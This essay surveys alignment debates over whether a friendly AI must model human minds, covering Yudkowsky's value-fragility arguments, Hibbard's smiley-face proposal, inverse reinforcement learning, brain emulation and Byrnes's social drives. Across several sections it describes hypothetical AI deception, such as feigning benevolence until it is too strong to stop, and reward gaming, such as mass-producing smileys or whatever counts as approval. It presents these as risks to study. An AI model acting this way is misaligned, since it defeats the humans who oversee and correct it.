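# Must a Friendly AI Understand Human Minds in Detail to Protect What People Value?

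## What the question asks

A friendly AI is a powerful artificial intelligence whose actions reliably serve what people value. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines an AI that makes real-world plans as friendly if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. This definition concerns the AI's conduct and deliberately leaves its internal design open. It does not require, for instance, "duplicating the human friendship instincts".

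How such a machine must work internally and what its builders must know are therefore separate questions. People who share the aim have disagreed for 25 years about how much knowledge of human minds is needed to achieve it.

In this debate, human values are the things people care about, including what they would endorse on reflection, which are not the same as whatever they happen to choose. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) illustrates why reflection matters with the example of an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800, which might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI does what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, is based on the same idea.

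### Why a capable machine with the wrong aims is dangerous

The argument does not depend on the machine hating anyone. These writers use "intelligence" to mean the ability to reach goals in many kinds of environment, which does not determine what the goals are. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, prefer the term "optimization power" because people associate "intelligence" with traits such as honesty and modesty. A machine that is extremely good at making paperclips might never decide that it has made enough, and a moral argument might not sway it.

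Yudkowsky and colleagues also point out that humans need scarce resources to survive, and that a system able to harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy might have other uses for it. Such a system might act benevolently until it was too strong to stop, since being destroyed would keep it from its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in a 2014 book. As Petersen (2016) summarises it in *Superintelligence as superethical*, there is no special reason to expect a superintelligence to share human goals, because nothing like human history will have shaped it. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step he denied, Caplan (2016) granted that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the neighbouring statements too full of jargon to judge.

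Giving an AI aims that are nearly right may not protect what people value. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that enforces whatever moral theory it is given, exactly as stated. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each replay one blissful moment. If told to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. An order to satisfy people's desires could also fail, since the genie could rewire people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.

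The genie is all-powerful and literal-minded by stipulation, but its literal-mindedness is easier to doubt than its power. A machine that understands ordinary speech would presumably recognize that nobody meant the order literally, though it might still not act on that. In each case, the order leaves out something about people that any listener would have taken for granted. The question is how much of this somebody has to spell out, and who has to do it.

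### Three claims that go by one name

Someone who says that a friendly AI "must understand human minds" could mean any of these:

- The AI must be built like a human brain.
- Its designers must know how human valuing works before they build it.
- The AI itself must come to model people, whatever its own design and whatever its makers knew.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. A machine designed nothing like a brain might model people in great detail. Whole brain emulation, which copies the structure of a particular person's brain from a scan and runs it as software, would produce something as brain-like as possible, but the engineers might have little idea why that person cares about anything. Or designers might learn a great deal about how people value things and build all of it into the AI, leaving it nothing more to find out.

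"Like a brain" can mean several things. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths distinguishes several levels at which a machine and a mind might correspond. They might share the power of neurons as computing units, or efficient mental strategies, or only the abstract problem they have to solve, just as jets and birds work differently but both have to deal with aerodynamics. Wanting AI to resemble the brain only at this last level is asking for much less than wanting a scan.

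Yudkowsky's 2001 text already separates the claims, though not very neatly. It rejects the demand for a brain-like design in its definition. It says that a fully friendly AI has to handle any moral question that a human could answer, and so must understand every factor that contributes to human ethics. It is less consistent about what the designers must know. Yudkowsky split the work into content (the AI gets a particular decision right), acquisition (it can learn what friendliness is) and structure (it wants to learn it), and held that only the problem of structure is peculiar to friendly AI. Given good structure, programmers who answered the AI's questions on gut instinct might be enough, with the stress on "might". Yet the same pages call for duplicating the hidden mental complexity that people use when they argue about morality, which seems to require a lot of cognitive science.

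The text also offers a working answer to what friendliness consists of, under the name "volition-based Friendliness". The AI avoids causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, tries to fulfil requests, and mostly hands the question of what is good back to individuals. Yudkowsky thought this would simplify a great many moral issues, but did not claim to be sure that volition was all there was to ethics. (Yudkowsky later asked people to point their links at a newer introduction, so the 2001 text is the origin of the question and not a last word on it.)

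By 2010 the Institute's short summary of the idea stated that human values are extremely complicated, that introspection does not reveal this complexity at a glance, and that an AI might learn them by looking at people, asking questions or scanning brains. On 1 March 2010 a contributor to LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, argued that research on friendly AI must reverse-engineer both consciousness and human notions of morality. The contributor therefore favoured pursuing whole brain emulation first, since copying a mind looked simpler than working out how one works. One reader replied that either route required neuroscience, but that in the plans then current for friendly AI, the AI would do it. Both accepted that there was a great deal to know about human morality, but they disagreed about whether the researchers or the AI had to know it.

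### Predicting, explaining, and describing the mechanism

How deep the knowledge must go is a separate question. An observer may be able to predict what people do, explain it by their beliefs, desires and errors, or describe the neural mechanism that produces it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, give an everyday example of prediction without explanation. A "smart pantry" records what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It always reorders milk, and it orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and has long managed it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry's records show that the owner eats Doritos whenever they are in reach, but not that the owner was deliberately limiting the supply. So the pantry orders large bags, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more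 Doritos than they want to.

The pantry correctly predicts that the Doritos will be eaten, but it can't explain why. The owner wants some Doritos, also wants to fit into their old clothes, and has trouble stopping. More data would improve the forecast without supplying this explanation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare inferring wants from behaviour to sonar, where a submarine commander needs the physics of sound in water to turn echo times into distances. An observer similarly needs a theory of how wants turn into behaviour to work back from behaviour to wants.

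The pantry example is fictional, but they also describe an audit of Facebook that found something similar. The algorithm that ranks friends' posts placed posts by friends from another group lower (Black friends' posts for White users in the United States, Muslim friends' posts for Hindu users in India), even after the auditors controlled for how interesting users found the content. When asked to think about it, users seemed to value both groups' posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. This difference and a laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias both suggest that hasty clicking is the cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the two algorithms differ in other ways too.

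Prediction and explanation are not entirely separate. Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, argue that a model which tracks the physical scene, but not what each person in it knows and believes, will predict the wrong action. For example, if a woman's husband moves her keys while she is out, she will look where she left them. A pantry doesn't need to track beliefs because its owner repeats the same few acts in the same kitchen. But a very good general predictor of people probably has to represent beliefs and desires in some form. Even then, it might represent them well enough to predict the next act without identifying which acts the person would call mistakes. Language models start out as predictors of what people write and are then usually trained further to act as assistants. Researchers can test how much explanation they pick up along the way.

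Knowledge of the neural mechanism is different again. Muehlhauser and Helm report an emerging consensus that pleasure is a "gloss" which certain "hedonic hotspots", in the ventral pallidum and other regions of the brain, add to sensations. Someone could know in complete detail how this works and still not know whether the pantry's owner would rather have the Doritos or the old clothes. One of Muehlhauser and Helm's examples of a disaster is a machine that sets out to maximise the gloss. People can also explain behaviour well without neuroscience. Griffiths told AI Impacts that children begin in infancy to infer what other people want from what they do. Deeper knowledge of the mind therefore does not automatically bring an observer closer to knowing what people value.

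### Policies, reward functions and planners

Machine learning has terms for describing the gap between what people do and what they value. A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. The pantry owner's policy would list what they eat at each hour and in each mood, for every possible state of the shelves. A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number that represents how much the agent values it. A planner is whatever turns the agent's reward function into its behaviour, including its biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy.

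In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, and training searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem for an agent that behaves optimally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning is one technique for value learning, the wider project of designing an AI to find out what people value from evidence, instead of writing the values in.

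Even if the policy already describes what the person will do, Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine may need the reward function to do better than the person or to act in a new environment. For example, a machine that copied the owner's policy would also copy the Doritos habit.

People do not behave optimally, so a common repair is to assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often and make only random errors. In the standard version, the chance of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so a person picks something worth one unit more than the only alternative about 2.7 times as often. But the pantry owner's lapses are systematic, since they happen whenever Doritos are within reach. A method that assumes random errors will wrongly infer that the owner strongly prefers to eat a bag every night.

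Better observation does not remove the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly. It can then predict every act, so watching for longer would teach it nothing, yet it still does not know the reward function. The owner might value Doritos above everything else in the kitchen and plan flawlessly, or value their health and an occasional treat but plan badly near an open bag. Both readings predict exactly the same eating. To choose between them, the observer needs a normative assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. People often judge each other irrational, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions of this kind.

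### Five positions

The main positions differ over who needs to know about human minds, and how deeply. Some writers hold more than one of them.

- An AI can think in ways quite unlike a brain and still be safe, as long as people succeed in giving it human values.
- The best starting point for a safe AI is the human brain, either through whole brain emulation or through a design that borrows from how the brain works.
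- Designers must first find out how people come to value things, and only then try to build a machine that shares those values.
- Designers can leave most of the study of human minds to the AI, provided they build it to learn what people value and to act on what it learns.
- An AI can protect people's ability to choose for themselves without modelling their minds closely, with the help of deference, a disposition to let people correct it, redirect it or switch it off.

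## The case that a safe AI can be unlike a brain but must be given human values

Yudkowsky's own answer is that an AI's design can differ from a brain's in almost every respect, but its aims have to come from people. The fullest statement of this is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a book published in 2008. With some help from later essays, the argument runs as follows:

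1. People can build intelligence in many ways, just as they can build flying machines that are not birds.
2. A mind's ability does not settle what it aims at.
3. Human values come from machinery that evolved in one species, and a mind with a different origin will not grow that machinery by default.
4. Human values have many parts, and losing even one of them could ruin the outcome.
5. So people must pass on the content of human values in detail, but they need not copy the design of the brain.

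### Many ways to build a mind

The comparison with flight comes from *Failure by Analogy*, a 2008 blog post in which Yudkowsky criticizes the habit of expecting a machine to work because it looks like something that works. The Wright brothers could have explained their wings to somebody who had never seen a bird. As the plane moves forward, the wings push air downward, and this holds the plane up. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because brains are networks too, a resemblance he considered superficial. By the same reasoning, we can't rule out that a machine could be intelligent just because it doesn't resemble a brain.

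The 2006 chapter makes this a claim about the range of possible minds. On a map of all possible minds, humans would occupy a tiny circle, and all biological life only a slightly larger one. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which share some molecular machinery that has hardly changed in two billion years. Natural selection produces complicated working machinery without being a mind.

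Knowing which kinds of minds are possible does not tell us which ones engineers will build. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, expects real AI systems to fill only a small part of the space of possible minds, as humans do. Pope also thinks that human values form in a fairly simple way, on principles not very different from those of deep learning, the method behind current AI. If so, the petunia comparison may be true but not much use for predicting the machines people make.

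But the first premise requires only one capable design that is unlike a brain, and today's neural networks probably qualify, since their units only crudely resemble neurons. Builders need not even understand why a design works. The Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke held it up. Yudkowsky's chapter warns that researchers might assemble a working AI from algorithms they do not understand, and then assume, with no better understanding, that it will be friendly.

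### Ability and aims

Yudkowsky uses the term "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for confusing what an AI can do with what it wants to do. An example is the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. The argument lacks a reason why the superintelligence would want to bake them. Predictions that a powerful AI will wipe out humanity, or that it will save millions of lives with new medicine, lack the same step.

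Yudkowsky argues that a mind with poor aims would not improve them just because it was clever, since it would judge any change by the aims it already had. His example is the old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. An alien that likes hard shells has no motive to make itself like soft skin, so an illustrator can't defend the picture by saying that an advanced alien would discover how soft human skin is and change its own tastes to match. Similarly, Yudkowsky would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now wants people to live and can foresee that the pill would lead him to kill them.

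This shows that a very capable mind could keep aims that people find worthless, but not how often that would happen. The chapter also describes the division of a mind into capability and motive as "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". If a system acquires both from the same training, they might be linked in ways the argument doesn't rule out.

### Where human values come from

The third premise rests on an evolutionary argument. Suppose that an adaptation needs ten genes, and that half the population has each gene, independently of the others. Then only one organism in 1,024 (2^10) has all ten. Natural selection can only weakly favour an adaptation that works so rarely. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if the parts it depends on are already nearly universal. People differ in many ways, but they share the same basic emotions. Joy, sadness,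 disgust, anger, fear and surprise appear in every known culture.

People stop noticing this equipment because everyone they meet has it, and they come to expect it in things that aren't human. The chapter describes an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The participants pictured it in strongly human terms, though less so than those who heard the same stories about God.

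An AI might still pick up human values by learning from people, and current language models train on an enormous amount of human writing. The argument therefore depends heavily on the words "by default". *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2011) calls the problem solvable but not trivially so, and proposes "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a basis for further reflection. The third premise is best read as a warning that making a machine intelligent does not by itself give it human values.

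The conclusion also doesn't follow from this premise alone. The genetic argument is about machinery that all humans share, and people in 1800 had it too, though many of their moral opinions were different. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky asks for inheritance from both "morals" and "metamorals", roughly the opinions people hold and whatever allows them to change those opinions.

### What losing one part would do

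The fourth premise combines two claims. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines the first as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program capturing them would be long. A fuller article, also called *Complexity of value*, argues for this from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. Nobody could encode that list in a page of Python, because it has many items and most of them need a further rule to separate the valuable kinds from the worthless ones. The article admits that this is an intuition, and that a firm proof would need a settled account of what makes anything valuable.

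Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* shows how complex a single human value can be. People don't mind that the laws of physics are the same every day, but they would mind playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even with slightly different colours in each round. A lack of anything new to learn doesn't fully explain boredom, because breathing teaches people nothing and they don't find it tedious.

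The second claim is that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component could ruin the outcome. In LessWrong's comparison, dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend. An AI with every human value except the love of novelty might produce a future close to that of the pleasure-maximising Golem Genie, with people replaying one perfect experience for ever. *Value is Fragile* predicts that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky holds that more than one component matters this much, but not that every component does.

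The phone number is a slightly awkward comparison, because phone numbers are short. Complexity and fragility don't always occur together. A photograph contains far more information than a phone number, but it survives the loss of many pixels. A missing value is dangerous because a powerful AI optimises strongly for the values it does have. If it maximises happiness and gives freedom no weight, it will trade away any amount of freedom for a little more happiness. A weaker or less single-minded system with the same gap might do little harm.

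How bad such a gap would be also depends on how value is measured. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers whether it would be easy to reach a future with most of the value of the best possible one, measuring value by which gambles people should prefer. If it is not easy, people should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Forethought does not find this intuitive, but still argues that reaching a future with most of the possible value would not be easy. This partly supports Yudkowsky, since a future could miss most of that value through some omission. But the same future might be a wonderful place to live, which is hard to reconcile with "almost nothing of worth".

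### Training an AI on smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to give machines good aims without listing what people value. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic emotion, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them. Hibbard described this emotion as "unconditional love for all humans".

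Yudkowsky's chapter asks whether such a machine, given enough power, would tile the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this absurd because a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy would be able to tell a smiley from a human face, which engineers could already train ordinary neural networks to do. Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one particular algorithm.

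In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that telling two things apart differs from knowing which things belong together. Any program can tell a photograph from a drawing because the pixels differ, but nothing in the pixels marks either as a smile. Suppose the training set contains three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. Later the machine comes across a fourth smile, a few galaxies and a molecular smiley face. "A smiling human" fits all the training labels, but so does "anything shaped like a smile". The two rules classify the molecular smiley differently, and the training data don't determine which one the machine will use.

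A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is any way of sorting images into positive and negative, there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each new labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a learner must see every possible image before only one concept is left. With two pixels, for example, there are four images and 16 concepts, and labelling three of the images leaves two concepts that disagree about the fourth. A learner that manages with fewer examples must favour some concepts from the start, a preference researchers call its inductive bias.

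People have inductive biases too, and what they want helps to shape them. Hibbard, who doesn't want a galaxy full of molecular smileys, finds it obvious that they are not smiles. But someone sorting paintings might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that earlier examples don't cover. Pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks would not teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, since nobody had to consider that question when labelling the pictures.

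Even a machine that always agreed with Hibbard about which human faces are smiling could wire people's faces into permanent smiles, because a smile is only a sign of what he cares about.

By then Hibbard had revised the proposal. In the 2004 version, the machine keeps learning what humans and their happiness are, and agreement from the people it currently recognises reinforces what it learns. Their happiness then reinforces its behaviour. Correction therefore continues after the first round of training, which looks like an improvement. In an email of June 2006, Yudkowsky dismissed the difference as irrelevant. He argued that while the machine is too weak to make molecular smileys, nobody corrects it about them, and once it can make them, the reinforcement from a vast number of smileys will outweigh its makers' frowns. *Magical Categories* adds that the revised machine might mass-produce whatever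 it counts as a programmer saying yes.

Hibbard is right that a superintelligent machine could tell a smiley from a face, but this doesn't show that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradict each other, because the machine might see the difference and still count both as positive. The enormous number of possible concepts, however, proves less than it seems to. *Counting Arguments and AI* criticises a similar argument by van Rooij and coauthors, who claim that human-like intelligence is out of reach for learning from data because even a short conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. It replies that behaviours resemble one another, so a learner need not treat each as a separate problem. Likewise, nearly all of Yudkowsky's concepts are arbitrary lists of images that no practical learner would consider. Yudkowsky accepts that a learner's bias excludes almost all of them, but the number of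 concepts doesn't show that a machine's bias would differ from a person's in the cases that matter.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a similar point in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but suggested that the key to intelligence might be the ability to form reliable deep abstractions, in which case a machine that could run a galaxy would surely have the concept of a happy person. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* makes a related objection: if a human proposed rewiring everyone to be happy in bottles of dopamine, most people would call that person insane, so it is strange to call the same plan superintelligent when it comes from a machine.

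These objections make the smileys an unlikely misunderstanding, but they don't rule out a machine that has the right concept and pursues something else. Another commenter suggested a better example, in which the AI adds a drug to the water supply that leaves everyone profoundly content. This example doesn't require the AI to be confused about faces, and the people really are content. It again illustrates the fourth premise, because the AI has left out the other things people care about.

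### Where the flight analogy stops

In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky asks people who hope to build intelligence to explain what they mean by it without pointing to a human. The Wright brothers could have explained flight without pointing to a bird, as a heavy object leaving the ground and moving through the air without support. Someone could perhaps explain intelligence in a similar way, as an ability to reach goals. Yudkowsky could apply the same test to friendly AI, but a friendly AI has to serve what people value, and there seems to be no way to specify that without pointing to people. A philosopher who thinks that any mind could work out what is good by reasoning alone would disagree, but the second premise would still leave open whether the mind would act on what it discovered.

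The analogy supports the freedom to design an AI unlike a brain, but it has no bearing on where the AI's values come from. A closer comparison might be a loudspeaker playing a nightingale's song. The loudspeaker has nothing like a bird's throat, but it reproduces the song very well, provided that somebody has recorded a nightingale. Yudkowsky similarly concludes that an AI need not resemble a brain but must get its values from humans. However, a recording can only repeat a song, and if the machine had to compose new songs that real nightingales would answer, either it or its builders would need to know something about how nightingales hear. A powerful AI would be in this harder position because it would often face situations that nobody had judged before.

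### Whether content can travel without design

If the right way to extend human values to new cases depends on the learner's biases, one solution is to give the machine biases like a person's. The surest way to do that may be to copy how people form concepts, which would mean copying part of the brain's design. "Content without design" would then be hard to maintain, at least for the part of the design that does the learning.

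Yudkowsky's conclusion can still hold if the machine generalises in its own way but treats human judgement as one more fact to find out. Faced with a molecular smiley, it would predict what people would say about the case if they understood it, instead of relying on its own category of smiles. Predicting people is also induction, so the same difficulty could return, with many models of human judgement fitting the same record. But the difficulty is probably milder for facts than for values. Very different minds predicting Mercury's orbit should reach nearly the same answer, because observations correct their errors. Observations can also correct a model of what people say, but they help less with what people would endorse on reflection, which nobody observes directly.

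On this reading, a safe AI can still be unlike a brain, but its builders have to give it more than a list of things people value. They also have to convey how people draw the boundaries of their concepts, argue about hard cases and change their minds. That is detailed knowledge of human cognition, even if it includes nothing about neurons. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as one of communication and holds that neither labelled examples nor written definitions will solve it, but it doesn't offer a method that would.

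In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky also acknowledged an advantage of the rival approach, which starts from a human brain. A kind person already has all the moral complexity that a friendly decision requires, whereas the builders of an alien design would have to put all of it in. He still preferred the alien design, and again used flight to explain why. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but easier than enlarging a living bird to the size of one.

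## The case for building safe AI on the model of the human brain

Yudkowsky granted that a kind person already has all the moral complexity a friendly AI needs. If so, builders could try to copy that complexity instead of specifying it. Researchers have proposed copying a whole person, only the drives that make people care about each other, or the way people form concepts. These proposals require very different amounts of understanding of the human mind.

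### Copying a whole person

Whole brain emulation seems to require the least understanding of human minds, because the copy would care about the same things as the original, whether or not anyone knew why. A LessWrong contributor argued for emulation in 2010, pointing out that the world already has many fairly sane and stable minds, so engineers would only need to speed them up.

The contributor compared two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe is friendly, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, they upload the minds of a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. If a few turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can stop them. The contributor also expected uploads to gain ability more slowly than a purpose-built AI, which would leave more time to stop them, and thought that ordinary people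 would find a sociopathic upload easier to understand than a subtly flawed AI.

Some readers added that designers of a new kind of AI can trade safety for speed, whereas an emulation that works at all will probably have roughly the right motives. They also argued that the brain is so tangled that an emulation might struggle to improve itself quickly. One reader reported that staff at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought it would probably be better if emulations came first, although it was much less clear that speeding up their development was the best use of money.

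Other readers doubted that a copy of a decent person would stay decent. Even the friendliest people have bad days, and power often corrupts. Making an upload more intelligent would probably change what it wanted, and uploads that altered themselves to multiply faster would eventually outnumber the rest. The contributor admitted that a bad upload could be worse than a bad AI in one respect, since a sociopath might enjoy torturing people and a paperclip maximiser would not.

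Another reader saw dangers in the steps toward emulating a human brain. If researchers practise on a lobster or a dog, the emulation might become powerful without being friendly to humans. If they start with a human, a small mistake about how neurons work might produce a sociopath. If they test brain regions separately, one of the partial models might become dangerous. The lobster scenario is hard to take seriously, but the concern about small mistakes has held up well.

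In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon treats emulation as a temporary stage. If human researchers can design an advanced AI, emulated researchers can design one faster, but they might also design it more carefully. A country with a four-year lead in an arms race could run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, giving them 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Salamon thought emulation would probably improve the odds, but was unsure whether anyone could make emulation arrive before brain-like AI, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up both.

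### Where emulation research stands

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. An accompanying article, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, says the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but emulating mice and humans will take an enormous investment. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

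Scanning a human brain is expensive, but the cost is falling. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that imaging one with today's electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel so that optical microscopes can see the connections between neurons, might cost around $4 billion. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) estimates $20–59 trillion for the electron microscope route. It extrapolates from plans for a mouse brain in which over 97% of the budget would pay for people to check the computer's tracing of neurons by hand. If AI takes over the checking, as the memo expects, the lower figures are more realistic.

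A scan alone isn't enough to emulate a brain, because a brain changes as it learns. Researchers have had the complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, for nearly four decades and still can't emulate it faithfully. The best simulation reproduces basic movements but cannot learn. To emulate a person for more than a few minutes, researchers would need the rules by which connections strengthen and weaken over hours and days. They can't get these rules from a scan that destroys the tissue, because it captures only one moment.

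The memo argues that small errors in these rules could matter a lot. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, but antidepressants and lack of sleep, which act on the chemistry of learning, alter emotion and memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be recognisably the same person with a different personality, which is close to what the 2010 reader feared. Emulation therefore does need a theory of how neurons change, though not a theory of what people value.

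Time is a bigger problem. According to the memo, a human emulation would still take about a year or more even if a highly capable AI took over the research tomorrow, because tissue preparation and animal tests can't go much faster. Each emulation would then need about 20,000 high-end AI chips to run at normal human speed. The thousand uploads envisioned in 2010 would therefore need half of the AI chips the memo forecasts for the whole world at the end of 2026, and Salamon's thousandfold speed-up would be far out of reach. One of Salamon's worries seems less serious, though, because by the memo's estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

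Building AI this way also raises a moral problem. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is incoherent at first, and engineers adjust her by trial and error until she can think. They then trick her into believing that she has escaped, erase her memory when she chooses badly, and induce fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts. If Emma is conscious, this treatment gravely wrongs her. An averaged brain also might not preserve anyone's values intact, in which case the engineers would have to work out which values to instil.

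### Copying the drives behind kindness

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, wants to copy much less of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience, rather like an artificial neural network. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape this learning. In Mineault and colleagues' summary, the learning subsystem includes the neocortex and makes up about 96% of the brain, while steering happens mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

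This division makes the task look more manageable. An adult's learned values are far too complicated to decipher, but Byrnes thinks they grow out of relatively simple innate circuits and a lifetime of experience. Researchers could work out the circuits that underlie social and moral feelings, edit them and write something similar into an AI's reward function. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, part of Byrnes's series, calls the result a "social-instinct AGI", as opposed to a "controlled AGI", whose designers choose a specific aim and build the AI to pursue it. Byrnes also argues that raising an AI in a loving family would not be enough, because a child's upbringing works on drives that the child already has.

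The latest version of the programme is *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026). It assumes that somebody has discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built an AI on the same principles, which so far pursues its rewards with no concern for anyone. The question is what reward function to give it. Byrnes concentrates on four human drives:

| Drive | What feels rewarding |
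|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend feels pleasure |
| Approval Reward | A friend thinks well of me |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy suffers |
| Provocation Reward | An enemy is upset with me |

Byrnes would leave out the last two, although removing an emotion altogether might make it harder for the AI to simulate what people feel. Sympathy alone is also unsafe. Like the Golem Genie, an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. In people it develops into pride, a self-image and respect for what others want, so a person who would like everyone to be happier still doesn't drug them against their will. Byrnes admits that the combined effect of the two drives is hard to predict and that nobody knows how strong each should be.

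The programme needs much theory that doesn't exist yet. To reward sympathy, the AI's designers must be able to identify which of its internal states represent another person's feelings. A detailed model of human emotions would help, but Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon. The AI must also feel sympathy for the right things. It might treat people the way people treat bacteria if its sympathy covers too little, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it covers too much.

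Mineault and colleagues find similar gaps in what neuroscience knows about reward. The best-understood example of a learned value comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when its singing sounds better than expected. Nobody has traced human affection or parental care in nearly as much detail. Human rewards also change with age, context and how much of something a person has just had, so there may be no single reward function to copy. Byrnes doesn't need an exact copy, but does need to know which parts of the human reward system produce kindness.

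### Copying how people form concepts

An AI with a drive to help people could still have a strange idea of what counts as helping. In 2015 the researcher Kaj Sotala suggested that the brain might learn concepts by fairly simple rules, which engineers could reproduce so that an AI would generalise as people do. Giving the machine these human inductive biases would directly address the problem of the molecular smileys.

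Sotala also considered a more optimistic hypothesis, that there may be one best way to organise the information for a given task and kind of data. If so, very different learners would arrive at similar concepts without anyone copying the brain. Programs that learned to represent words as lists of numbers offered some support. The difference between "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", although nobody had programmed this in. But these programs had learned from human language, as Sotala acknowledged, so they might simply have absorbed human concepts from it.

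Sotala therefore proposed comparing an AI's internal representations with brain scans. Neuroscientists had already made such comparisons between people. In one experiment, researchers used brain activity from all but one participant to train a program to identify whether someone was reading a word for a tool or a dwelling. The program could then usually identify which kind of *picture* the remaining person was looking at, with reliable results for 8 of 12 people. Engineers could look for the same kind of match between a person and an AI, or train the AI to produce one.

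Later evidence partly supports the optimistic hypothesis. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared human brain activity with over 600 language and vision models and found that, during training, models came to resemble the brain before their performance improved. But Mineault and colleagues report that vision models' scores on a standard set of brain comparisons have barely changed in six years, even as AI improved greatly. The two findings are compatible if ordinary training brings a model part of the way towards human concepts and then stops helping. The measurements are also crude. In one study, a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain activity equally well.

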